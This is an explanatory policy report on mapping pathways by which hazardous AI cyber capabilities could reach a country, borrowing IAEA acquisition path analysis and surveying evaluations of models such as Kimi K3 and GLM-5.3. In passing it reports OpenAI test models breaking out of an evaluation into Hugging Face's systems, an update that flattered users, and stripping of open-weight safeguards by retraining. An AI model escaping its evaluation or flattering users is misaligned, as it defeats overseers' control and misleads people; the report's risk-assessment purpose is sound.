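# Mapping how hazardous AI capabilities could reach a country or other jurisdiction

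## What does it mean for an AI capability to reach a jurisdiction?

A hazardous AI capability is something an AI model can do, such as breaking into a computer network without human help, that removes a real obstacle to serious harm. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the first models with such capabilities, so for most governments these capabilities come from abroad. A jurisdiction is the territory and people over which a government, or a body such as the European Union, can make and enforce rules. Mapping the pathways into a jurisdiction means finding out which developers could supply a hazardous capability, how they release their models, who stores and runs those models, and who could use them to do damage there. Analysts then rank the pathways and watch them for change.

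### Weights and who holds them

The models in question are large neural networks, software that learns patterns from huge amounts of data. The software stores what it learns in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers are useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

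A developer can keep a model's weights and let people use the model over the internet, through a chat application or an API, an interface by which other software sends requests. The weights of a hosted model like this, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer or with a cloud company licensed to run them. A developer can also publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples of these open-weight models. People often call them "open source", but most of these releases leave out the training code and data. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a hosted model to a helper whose every interaction is controlled by a company, and an open-weight model to a helper you can take home and use as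 you please.

A model's release route is the way its developer makes it available. Four routes matter here: internal use only, access for selected partners, a public hosted service, and downloadable weights. A developer can always make a model more open, and it can restrict or withdraw a model it still hosts. Once it has published the weights, it cannot close the model again, because nobody can recall the copies.

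Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some are in the weights, such as trained refusals, and others are around the model, such as filters on requests and answers or checks on who holds an account. The developer controls all of them when a model is hosted, but the user does when its weights are open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a user can leave the filters off and undo the refusals with further training. The paper also compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this for users of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

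Model hubs and inference providers both stand between developers and users, and are easy to confuse. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes model files, while an inference provider runs models on its own machines and sells access. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes developers from providers and notes that some firms, such as Google and Amazon, are both, while Meta only develops models and Deep Infra only runs models made by others. In the OECD's data from April 2025, the United States, China and France led in developing open-weight models. The largest offerings in that data came from providers in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore, so a request to a Chinese model may well run on a Dutch provider's machines.

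A hub can take a file down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people already have, whereas an inference provider can see requests as they come in and can close an account. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once the files are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of visibility first among the misuse risks of open release. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, helped write the framework.

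### When a skill becomes a hazard

Many impressive AI capabilities endanger nobody. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank), proposes a test for identifying the dangerous ones. A capability counts as dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint" on a plausible route to harm. Musheno treats the danger as significant if more people can then cause the harm, or can cause it much faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or with better concealment.

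Musheno explains this with a metaphor of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how difficult the harm is to bring about, not how severe it would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach the gate, including money, expertise, equipment, materials and staff. Every actor starts with some rungs, but a state laboratory has most of the ones it needs and a novice has very few. A model adds whichever rungs it can, so the same model can get one actor through the gate and leave another far below it.

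Consider a network intrusion. Somebody has to find a flaw, get in through it, gain wider permissions and move from machine to machine. A model that explains computer networks beautifully leaves most of that work to be done. One that carries out the whole chain unaided removes the need for skilled people, whom many would-be attackers lack, and few obstacles remain after that because the entire operation happens online. (OpenAI's own test models went through these steps in July 2026, when they broke out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems.)

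People who use AI for biological work still face physical obstacles. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a separate trial, 153 people did laboratory work, and AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a sequence of steps. AI had made it easier to know what to write, but people still needed materials, equipment and practical skill. The trial offers only limited reassurance, because it used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a modest effect.

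It also concerns novices. A well-equipped laboratory is much closer to being able to use such a capability. In 2026 researchers used AI to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and recovered 16 working viruses from the nearly 300 designs they synthesised and tested. They needed expert staff, specially tuned models and extensive screening.

The essay gives no scale for measuring the height of a gate, so this is a way of framing the problem more than a method. The framing is useful because "a dangerous model has reached us" is too vague to investigate, and it makes an analyst name the harm, the actor and the obstacle that the model removes. Local conditions also matter. Tse and colleagues estimate risk from four things together: the setting in which people deploy the model, the source of the threat, the capability, and the resilience of the society exposed to it.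 The same attackers with the same model would face different gates in a country with well-defended hospitals than in one with neglected systems.

### Three senses of "reach"

A capability can reach a jurisdiction through *presence*, when someone holds the model's weights on its territory. It can also do so through *remote use*, when a person on the territory uses a model that runs elsewhere, or through *outside harm*, when a person elsewhere, or an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision), causes damage on the territory.

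The location of a model's weights does not determine whether a country's residents can obtain or use the model. A cloud company may keep a copy of a hosted model in a local data centre without any resident being able to take the weights. A model can also have a million daily users in a country where no copy is stored.

Governments tend to start with a list of domestic AI companies, since those are the ones they can find and regulate. For example, a regulator in a hypothetical country might keep a register of fourteen such firms, all law-abiding.

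An AI capability can reach a country through remote use, in which a resident uses a model running on machines abroad. For example, a resident with a grudge against a former employer opens an account with a foreign inference provider that has no office, staff or machines in the country. The provider offers an open-weight model from a third country with its safeguards removed, and the resident uses it to break into the employer's network. The regulator would not learn of this from the fourteen firms on the register, even if they reported everything they do, because none of them was involved.

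Now suppose that a criminal group on another continent downloads the same model, runs it on its own machines and disables the booking system of a hospital in our invented country. This is outside harm. No resident has used the model, and the hospital may never find out that the attackers used AI. Even a complete register of the country's AI companies and users would not include the group.

The register is not much better as a guide to presence, since the holder of a downloaded model may be a university, a bank or a hobbyist. More sophisticated rules also have this weakness. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, includes a rule under which domestic computing providers must report large AI training runs. The rule gives a government more information about the providers it covers, but it may not cover offshore providers, foreign laboratories or unreported clusters of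 chips.

### The parts of a pathway

The register lacks the chain that connects a developer somewhere to a harm within the jurisdiction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a simple chain with three links: a hazard (a model with offensive cyber abilities), an event (an attack) and a consequence (such as damage to critical infrastructure). This is enough for asking whether to limit the model, strengthen defences or contain the damage. But it is too coarse for a jurisdiction because it leaves out how the attacker got the model, which belongs between the hazard and the event. A jurisdiction's map has to include those steps. Six parts cover most cases, and they are set out here for the two invented attacks.

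| Part | Meaning | The resident with a grudge | The attack on the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who trains the model | A company in a third country | The same company |
| Release route | How the developer makes it available | Downloadable weights | Downloadable weights |
| Channel | How the model, or access to it, gets to the user | The inference provider's website | A model hub |
| Host | Whose machines run it | The inference provider | The criminal group |
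| User | Who directs it | A resident | A group on another continent |
| Harm | What happens, and to whom | A break-in at a local firm | A hospital loses its booking system |

Both pathways begin with the same release but use different channels. Deleting the file from the hub would not remove the copy held by the resident's provider, and customer checks by that provider would not affect the criminal group. In the hospital's case, only the harm occurs within the country's borders, so the government has to rely on its own defences and whatever help it can get from abroad.

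Real pathways are more complicated than the six rows. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models that are modified and redistributed in many stages, often across several jurisdictions, so a middle link may repeat. For example, the person who stripped the safeguards from the resident's model may live in yet another country. Theft bypasses the release route, and an AI agent that escapes its operator's control has no user in the ordinary sense.

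### Why governments without a developer want a map

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht counts 193 countries that have no frontier AI developer to tax and regulate. He argues that they bear the risks anyway, because criminals everywhere can use the tools and a technology can threaten a country once its adversaries have it. His main worry is economic, that these countries will be cut off from the best models. This is a reason to use a map of hazards carefully, because the routes that bring in a dangerous capability also bring in the tools for defending against it.

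Above all, these governments lack information. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for public release, and gave access to 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute also got access, but most governments did not. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) concluded that most decision-makers outside this group lacked the data, tools or networks to prepare for the next crisis. A government without access cannot test the model, but it can still work out how the model, or a later one with similar abilities, might reach people who would use it against the country's hospitals.

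How far a map extends can also affect where a country spends its effort. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models what happens after a capability first appears. In the model, the cost of reproducing the capability falls, more actors find it worth acquiring, and measures such as export controls delay its spread but don't contain it permanently. The other inputs to the harm may stay scarce. A country with no say over any AI developer can still require companies that make custom DNA to screen what customers request, and a map that extends all the way to the harm will include that step.

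### A practice without a standard method

No government, standards body or research group appears to have published a standard method for mapping how hazardous AI capabilities could reach a jurisdiction. Methods for AI risk assessment in general are also unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what the state of the art in risk modelling is, even though the EU's Code of Practice asks AI developers to use it. The paper traces current work to five research traditions, including nuclear safety engineering and the measurement of cybersecurity risk, and considers none sufficient alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing AI standards mostly address narrow systems and that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still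 immature. Both papers start from AI systems rather than territories, so methods for assessing how capabilities could reach a territory are probably even less developed.

Some existing methods partly address how AI capabilities reach a jurisdiction. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) named five technology pathways that undermine controls on large computing clusters: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open-weight models. This list classifies technologies but doesn't show where they end up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of holding back open-weight releases, suggests that future research could model leakage, theft, independent development and foreign release as separate channels, each with its own rate. The closest to a complete procedure is acquisition path analysis, which nuclear safeguards inspectors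 use to list the ways a state could obtain material for a weapon. Applying it to AI would mean accounting for the fact that anyone who holds a model file can copy it.

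## How do analysts draw a map of pathways?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, has analysed paths to weapons material since the 1980s. At first, its staff worked out, plant by plant, how a state could remove material from an inspected facility and how long it would need to make that material usable in a weapon. They used the answers to write a checklist of inspections. These checklists covered only the plants a state had declared, and inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light in the early 1990s. The IAEA now analyses the state as a whole and looks for every plausible route, declared or secret.

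### Acquisition path analysis

In a paper for its Board of Governors, the IAEA (2014) described acquisition path analysis as a structured way to find the technically plausible paths by which a state could acquire material for a nuclear weapon. The analysis does not cover how the state would build the weapon. It also does not consider whether the state wants one, so the IAEA can run it on a country that nobody suspects.

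*Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) lists the four steps in the IAEA's internal guide. Analysts first gather information on the state's past, present and planned nuclear activities. They then identify the technically plausible paths and draw them. Next, they assess whether the state could carry out each step on a path. Finally, they estimate how long each whole path would take.

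Most of the information comes from the state's own declarations and from inspections. The rest comes from satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and other open sources. Renda, Kim and colleagues, in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, conclude that open sources add little where inspectors have already verified a declaration. Open sources may be all an analyst has on secret facilities, but they are also least reliable there, because a state that hides a plant will try to mislead anyone looking for it.

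Analysts draw each path to end at a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. A path is technically plausible if the state could obtain that much within five years. At each step, the state does one of five things: it produces raw uranium or thorium itself, diverts material it has declared, misuses a declared plant, processes material in a secret plant, or imports material secretly.

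Analysts get the details of each step from the IAEA's Physical Model, a collection of documents on the processes that lead to weapons-usable material and the signs each one leaves. The model grades a sign as a strong indicator if it is necessary and sufficient for an activity, medium if it is necessary but not sufficient, and weak if it is neither.

The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and secretly separate the plutonium. For each of these four steps, the IAEA sets itself the technical objective of detecting it.

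It can't pursue every objective with the same effort. An objective gets higher priority if the state has the technical ability to complete the path, if the material is close to weapons use, if inspectors can address the step effectively, and if many paths run through it. The priorities then determine how often inspectors carry out each check and how thoroughly. Bytchkov and Cooley, in *IAEA Safeguards System*, object that the results depend on what each evaluation group believes a state can do. The finished plans are also internal documents, which even the state concerned doesn't see. (Estimates of how long a path takes are a further weak point, and they matter most for ranking.)

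### Paths as a graph

Listner, Canty and colleagues propose a more formal procedure that other analysts could repeat in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. They draw the state's options as a directed graph, in which the nodes are forms of material and the arrows are processes that turn one form into another. Several arrows can connect the same two nodes, because a state might enrich uranium by misusing a declared plant or by building a secret one. The analyst always keeps the arrow for a secret plant, but deletes the arrow for misuse if the state has no declared enrichment plant.

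Experts grade each arrow from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) on technical difficulty, time and cost. An arrow's weight is the mean of its three grades, and a path's length is the sum of its arrows' weights, so the shortest path is the most attractive. Software finds every path from the starting point to weapons-usable material and sorts them by length.

An example with invented numbers shows why the software keeps the long paths too. Suppose that diverting spent fuel has a weight of 2/3, secretly extracting the plutonium a weight of 2, and turning it into metal a weight of 1. The length of this path is 11/3. A second path, through secret enrichment, has a length of 16/3. Listner and colleagues define the value of success on a path, *d*, as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path in question. That gives 1 for the plutonium path and 11/16,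 or about 0.69, for the enrichment path. If β is the chance that inspectors miss the activity, and *b* is what the state loses when they catch it, the state can expect

*d*β − *b*(1 − β).

Suppose instead that *b* is 1 and the inspectors concentrate on the plutonium path, missing it 20% of the time and the enrichment path 80% of the time. The state can then expect 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from plutonium and 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35 from enrichment, so enrichment is now the better path for the state, even though it is longer. Listner and colleagues therefore treat inspection as a game between the state and the inspectors, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

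In *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA’s State-Level Concept*, Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) ran the procedure on a hypothetical state with a spreadsheet and a Python program. For real states, the procedure lacks an important input, because nobody knows how to estimate the chance of missing a secret facility. Listner and colleagues offer four suggestions, one of which is to use the 10% miss rate of fully inspected declared plants, but they concede that it is hardly possible to validate that figure.

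The IAEA now has its own software for this work, described in *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026). Each evaluation group uses it to carry out its path analysis and applies the same goals for how well inspections must cover a path. The group sets a performance target for each technical objective, and the tool calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection that would meet the target. Using a standard tool partly addresses Bytchkov and Cooley's complaint about consistency, although it can't improve the judgements people enter into it.

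### From nuclear material to AI capabilities

Any adaptation of this method to AI is untested, but the method has been moved to a new field before. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) describes a workshop that applied it to an invented treaty limiting two states to 500 deployed nuclear warheads each. One cheating path was to load reserve warheads onto reserve aircraft, which raised the number deployed to 660. It was harder to decide how many extra warheads should count as a violation worth detecting, because a few might threaten nobody, but even one could be a sign of cheating on a larger scale.

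An AI map has the same difficulty, because "dangerous cyber skills" is too vague to define where a path ends. Analysts therefore start by choosing one capability, one type of actor and one time horizon.

The capability takes the place of the significant quantity, and it should be something a tester could check. One example is that the model can break into a test network built to resemble a regional hospital's, with no human help after the first instruction, for less than $10,000. A biological capability would need its own map, with links for materials and laboratory work.

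The class of actor matters because some actors can use a link much more easily than others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses multipliers to represent how exposed a model is to each type of actor under each release route. When only vetted customers have access, the multiplier is about a hundred times higher for states, which can pose as legitimate customers, than for low-skilled actors, who rarely pass identity checks. These figures are modelling assumptions, but a single map for "malicious users" would hide such a difference.

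A horizon of one or two years seems more sensible for AI than the IAEA's five, which suits an industry that builds reactors. AI changes faster, and ChatGPT did not exist five years ago. Analysts would have to redraw the map well before the one or two years are up.

Analysts can then list the nodes. In an AI map, a node is the capability in a particular form and place, such as weights on the developer's servers, files on a model hub, or a copy running at an inference provider. A link is whatever moves the capability from one node to the next, such as a release, a download or a theft. The last node is the target of the attack. A pathway has six parts. The developer, the host and the harm become nodes, the release route and the channel become links, and the user is the actor fixed at the start.

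Analysts draw a link if the actor could use it within the horizon, even if nobody has used it yet. They should keep these possible links separate from links they know to be open. Similarly, Renda and colleagues say that evidence can, in principle, prove that a state has a nuclear plant, but whether the state could build one in time is always partly a matter of judgement.

Analysts create a record for each link. The third column shows invented entries for one link, in which a criminal group rents GPUs (the chips that run large models) from a domestic cloud company and loads a model from a hub.

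| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What shows that the link exists, and how strong that is | The company rents out suitable GPUs; no known criminal use |
| Cost | What the actor has to pay | About $12,000 a month for one server |
| Time | How long it takes to obtain the model, and then to put it to use | Hours to obtain; days or weeks to use well |
| Skill and hardware | What the actor must know and have | A competent systems administrator; one server with eight GPUs |
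| Visibility | Who could notice, and what they would see | The cloud company sees the customer, the payments and how hard the chips are working |
| Control points | Who could delay or stop it, and how | The company can check customers and close accounts |

Time needs two entries, one for obtaining a model and one for becoming able to use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates these in its model of open-weight releases, where publication cuts the time to obtain the model to zero but an actor may still need time to deploy it. Visibility and control also need separate rows, because whoever can see a transfer may be unable to stop it. Where analysts have no information, they should enter "unknown" so the next person knows what to look for.

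### A map for an invented country

One example is the invented country with the register of fourteen AI firms, which has 12 million people and no frontier developer. Two of the firms are cloud companies that rent out GPUs. The government is worried that criminals will gain access to AI that can break into networks unaided, and its analysts use the hospital test as their threshold. They consider criminal groups that have IT staff and a few hundred thousand dollars but could not train a frontier model themselves, and they look 18 months ahead.

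Suppose one foreign developer has a model that passes the test. The developer sells access to the public, with safeguards, and has not published the weights. The analysts find seven nodes and draw eleven links between them.

| Link | From | To | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign developers | Hosted service | The developer opens the model to the public | Open |
| 2 | Foreign developers | Model hub | This developer, or a rival that has caught up, publishes weights | Possible |
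| 3 | Hosted service | Model hub | Another company trains a model on the service's outputs (distillation) and publishes it | Possible |
| 4 | Foreign developers | Group's own machines abroad | Somebody steals or leaks the weights | Possible |
| 5 | Model hub | Foreign inference provider | The provider loads the model and sells access | Ready once 2 or 3 opens |
| 6 | Model hub | Domestic GPU cloud | The group rents GPUs and loads a copy | Ready once 2 or 3 opens |
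| 7 | Model hub | Group's own machines abroad | The group downloads a copy | Ready once 2 or 3 opens |
| 8 | Hosted service | Network in the country | The group attacks through an account | Unknown; depends on the safeguards |
| 9 | Foreign inference provider | Network in the country | The group attacks through the provider | Ready once 5 opens |
| 10 | Domestic GPU cloud | Network in the country | The group attacks from rented GPUs | Ready once 6 opens |
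| 11 | Group's own machines abroad | Network in the country | The group attacks from its own machines | Ready once 4 or 7 opens |

The arrows form eight paths from the developers to the network. One goes through the hosted service alone, and one is theft. Three begin with published weights and three with a distilled model. In each set of three, one path goes through a foreign provider, one through the domestic cloud and one through the group's own machines.

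The analysts can learn much from the map before anyone assigns a probability. The domestic GPU clouds are the only host on the government's territory, and they lie on just two of the eight paths, while model hubs lie on six. Strict customer checks at the domestic clouds might be worth having, but everyone else could still get the same files from the hub. All eight paths end at a network in the country, so a better-defended hospital is harder to attack whichever way the model arrives. The twelve firms on the register that aren't cloud companies don't appear on the map.

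The status column also shows what to watch for. When a developer publishes weights that pass the test, three paths will open at once, because everything after link 2 is already in place. Until then, the hosted service is the only path that may be open, and the most useful thing for the government to find out is how well that service's safeguards work.

The number of paths does not measure risk, because one path that criminals use every week poses more risk than six that stay closed.

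### Where the nuclear comparison fails

IAEA inspectors rely mainly on accountancy. They compare the material a plant reports with the material that is there, and a diversion shows up as a shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. Copies of a published file can also follow every arrow in the graph at once while the original stays on the hub, whereas a kilogram of plutonium can follow only one arrow at a time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that even when weights reach only a small group, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further.

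Copying also removes most of the delay. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into finished metal components for a bomb, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium, and it schedules its inspections accordingly. A group that finds a suitable model on a hub can have it running within days, which leaves little time to detect the transfer and respond. Controls are therefore mostly useful before the model is published or at the target.

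Chips behave more like nuclear material, because two people can't use the full capacity of the same chip at the same time. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists developing models that run only on specific hardware as one measure, which would make leaked weights hard to use without that hardware. Ordinary models have no such restriction, and *The Closing Window* describes it as very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of chips that nobody monitors.

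AI also has no inspectorate. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the IAEA's system is the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, and states accept it in exchange for access to civil nuclear technology. Foreign developers have no duty to send the invented country a declaration, and criminal groups will not send one. The country's analysts therefore have to work mainly from open sources, which nuclear analysts trust least when someone is hiding something. They are also studying an unknown number of groups in unknown places, whereas the IAEA studies one state at a time.

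Most of the links are also lawful. In the arms control version of the method, Allen and colleagues set the chance of detection at zero for any activity the treaty allows, because nobody needs to look for it. Downloading an open-weight model is ordinary, so an analyst learns very little from seeing it happen. In the Physical Model's terms, a download is at best a medium indicator, and for most paths a weak one.

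Finally, AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's Physical Model. Physics and chemistry limit the ways of making plutonium, and the IAEA has had decades to write them down. There is no agreed list of the ways an AI model can spread or the signs it leaves, and new ones may appear. Two competent teams could therefore draw different maps of the same country. If they then added up the weights along each path, as Listner and colleagues do, a team that split a download into three steps could make the same path look longer and less attractive than a team that counted it as one. Analysts can't claim that an AI map contains every plausible path, only those they thought of.

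I think the method is still worth borrowing, because much of it doesn't depend on any property of plutonium.

An analyst can still choose an end point, list the paths to it without accusing anyone, include the unattractive ones, set an objective for each link and prioritize links that many paths share. Leaving out intent especially helps a government whose map includes companies in allied countries.

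Published models of AI risk, such as the hazard-to-harm chains in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, usually cover a later part of the route, which begins at the target. In the invented country, analysts could therefore attach a hazard-to-harm flowchart to the last node and trace how a break-in at a hospital leads to lost bookings, postponed operations and harm to patients.

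## Which developers can supply the capability, and how soon do others follow?

The invented country's analysts put all "foreign developers" into one node at the start of their map. To use the map, they need to name the companies that already have a model able to break into networks unaided and those likely to have one within 18 months. This list changes fast. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it to be the most capable Chinese model. By June 2026, another Chinese company, Z.ai, had the open-weight model with the best cyber skills, GLM-5.2. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and by September Z.ai was ahead again with GLM-5.3.

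### Where the names come from

The earliest evidence that a model has a hazardous capability usually comes from its developer. Several large developers set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protection, and report how a new model did in a system card published with the model. Anthropic reported such a capability when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and Z.ai did so on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

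Analysts can generally believe a developer that admits to a dangerous capability, but they can't conclude much from silence. A developer may use a model internally for months before announcing it, and each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer may also be unaware of what its model can do. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded the later stages of training.

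Companies also have commercial reasons to talk up their own models or criticise a rival's. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written at Anthropic, argues that the public now has access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. That may be right, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an analyst would want an independent check.

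Government institutes do some of that checking. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run the same tests on models from different developers, and they can test closed models with the safeguards switched off, so refusals don't hide what a model can do. But they publish results for only a few models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's first public analysis of the subject, reports on just two new open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each might have been the best at cyber when it came out.

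A test can also miss a capability the model has. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and testers have to decide how many to pay for. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which the firm Lyptus Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex two million tokens per task. The model could then do half of the tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the task length at which it succeeded half the time rose to 10.5 hours. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep says the biggest differences in his firm's tests came from the software around the model, not the choice of model. A published score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of what the model can do.

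General capability indices cover far more developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which an analyst can use to spot a company that no institute has tested. However, the index includes only models with enough public results, and Epoch notes that leading closed developers do not always release their best models. A single average can also hide a jump in one skill. For example, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai says that further training alone more than doubled its results on exploitation benchmarks.

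Private testers fill some of the gaps. Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, testing it on work that ranged from small technical tasks to open-ended research on real targets. The model did best on the small tasks.

Nobody outside a company can test a model that the company hasn't disclosed. Analysts can sensibly assume that each leading developer has a better model in-house than any it has released, and can give those models their own entry, marked "unknown".

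### Who is on the list

The list below uses public evidence from before December 2026, and the models it names may not be each company's newest. Several entries refer to The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Digital Today reported GPT-5.5's result on it, and the results for Kimi K3 come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

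| Type | Developer | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, closed | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones | AISI |
| US, closed | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts | Digital Today |
| US, closed | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 156 on the ECI in May 2026, against 158 for GPT-5.5 | Epoch AI |
| US, closed | Meta | Muse Spark scored 155 on the ECI in April 2026 | Epoch AI |
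| US, closed | xAI | Grok 4 was level with OpenAI's o3 on the ECI in July 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese, open-weight | Z.ai | CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues |
| Chinese, open-weight | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Chinese, open-weight | DeepSeek | V4-Pro matched a US model five months older on short cyber tasks | AISI |
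| Chinese, mixed | Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus, a hosted model, scored 149 on the ECI in spring 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Other | 360 Security Technology (China) | Its founder calls its Tulongfeng system "China's version of Mythos" | SC Media |
| Other | Sakana AI (Japan) | It claims that Fugu Ultra, which coordinates several models, rivals Mythos Preview in engineering and science | SC Media |

The evidence is much stronger for some of these developers than for others. Government testers have watched models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek attempt cyberattacks. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba are listed on the inference that a company with a strong general model could probably build a strong cyber model. The only evidence for 360 and Sakana is the companies' own claims. Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral AI in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United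 Arab Emirates, have also published model weights and belong on a watch list.

A company can also fit more than one type in the table, supplying models of quite different strength through two pathways. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but offers some of the strongest only as hosted services. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5 as a hosted model, and gpt-oss-120b scored 9 points lower on Epoch's index.

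### What the testers found in Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, so governments had it a few days before the weights were due.

The testers used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The benchmark has 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all from after 2023. A model gets credit for each stage. It must first reach the faulty code and make it crash, then read and write memory that should be off limits, then take control of what the program does next, and finally run any code it chooses on the target, which is called arbitrary code execution. TechInformed counts 16 graded capabilities across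 these stages.

Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The difference was largest at the last stage, which the best US models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 reached on none.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, within the limit of 100 million tokens.

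From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once somebody directs it and gives it a way in. The simulation is easier than most real networks. It has no defenders, a model loses nothing by setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a path to the end exists. It also starts after the break-in, so it covers less than the invented country's hospital test, in which the model has to get in too. (Some real hospitals may not be much better defended than the simulation.)

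The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, and someone with an ordinary account would get less out of the US models. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

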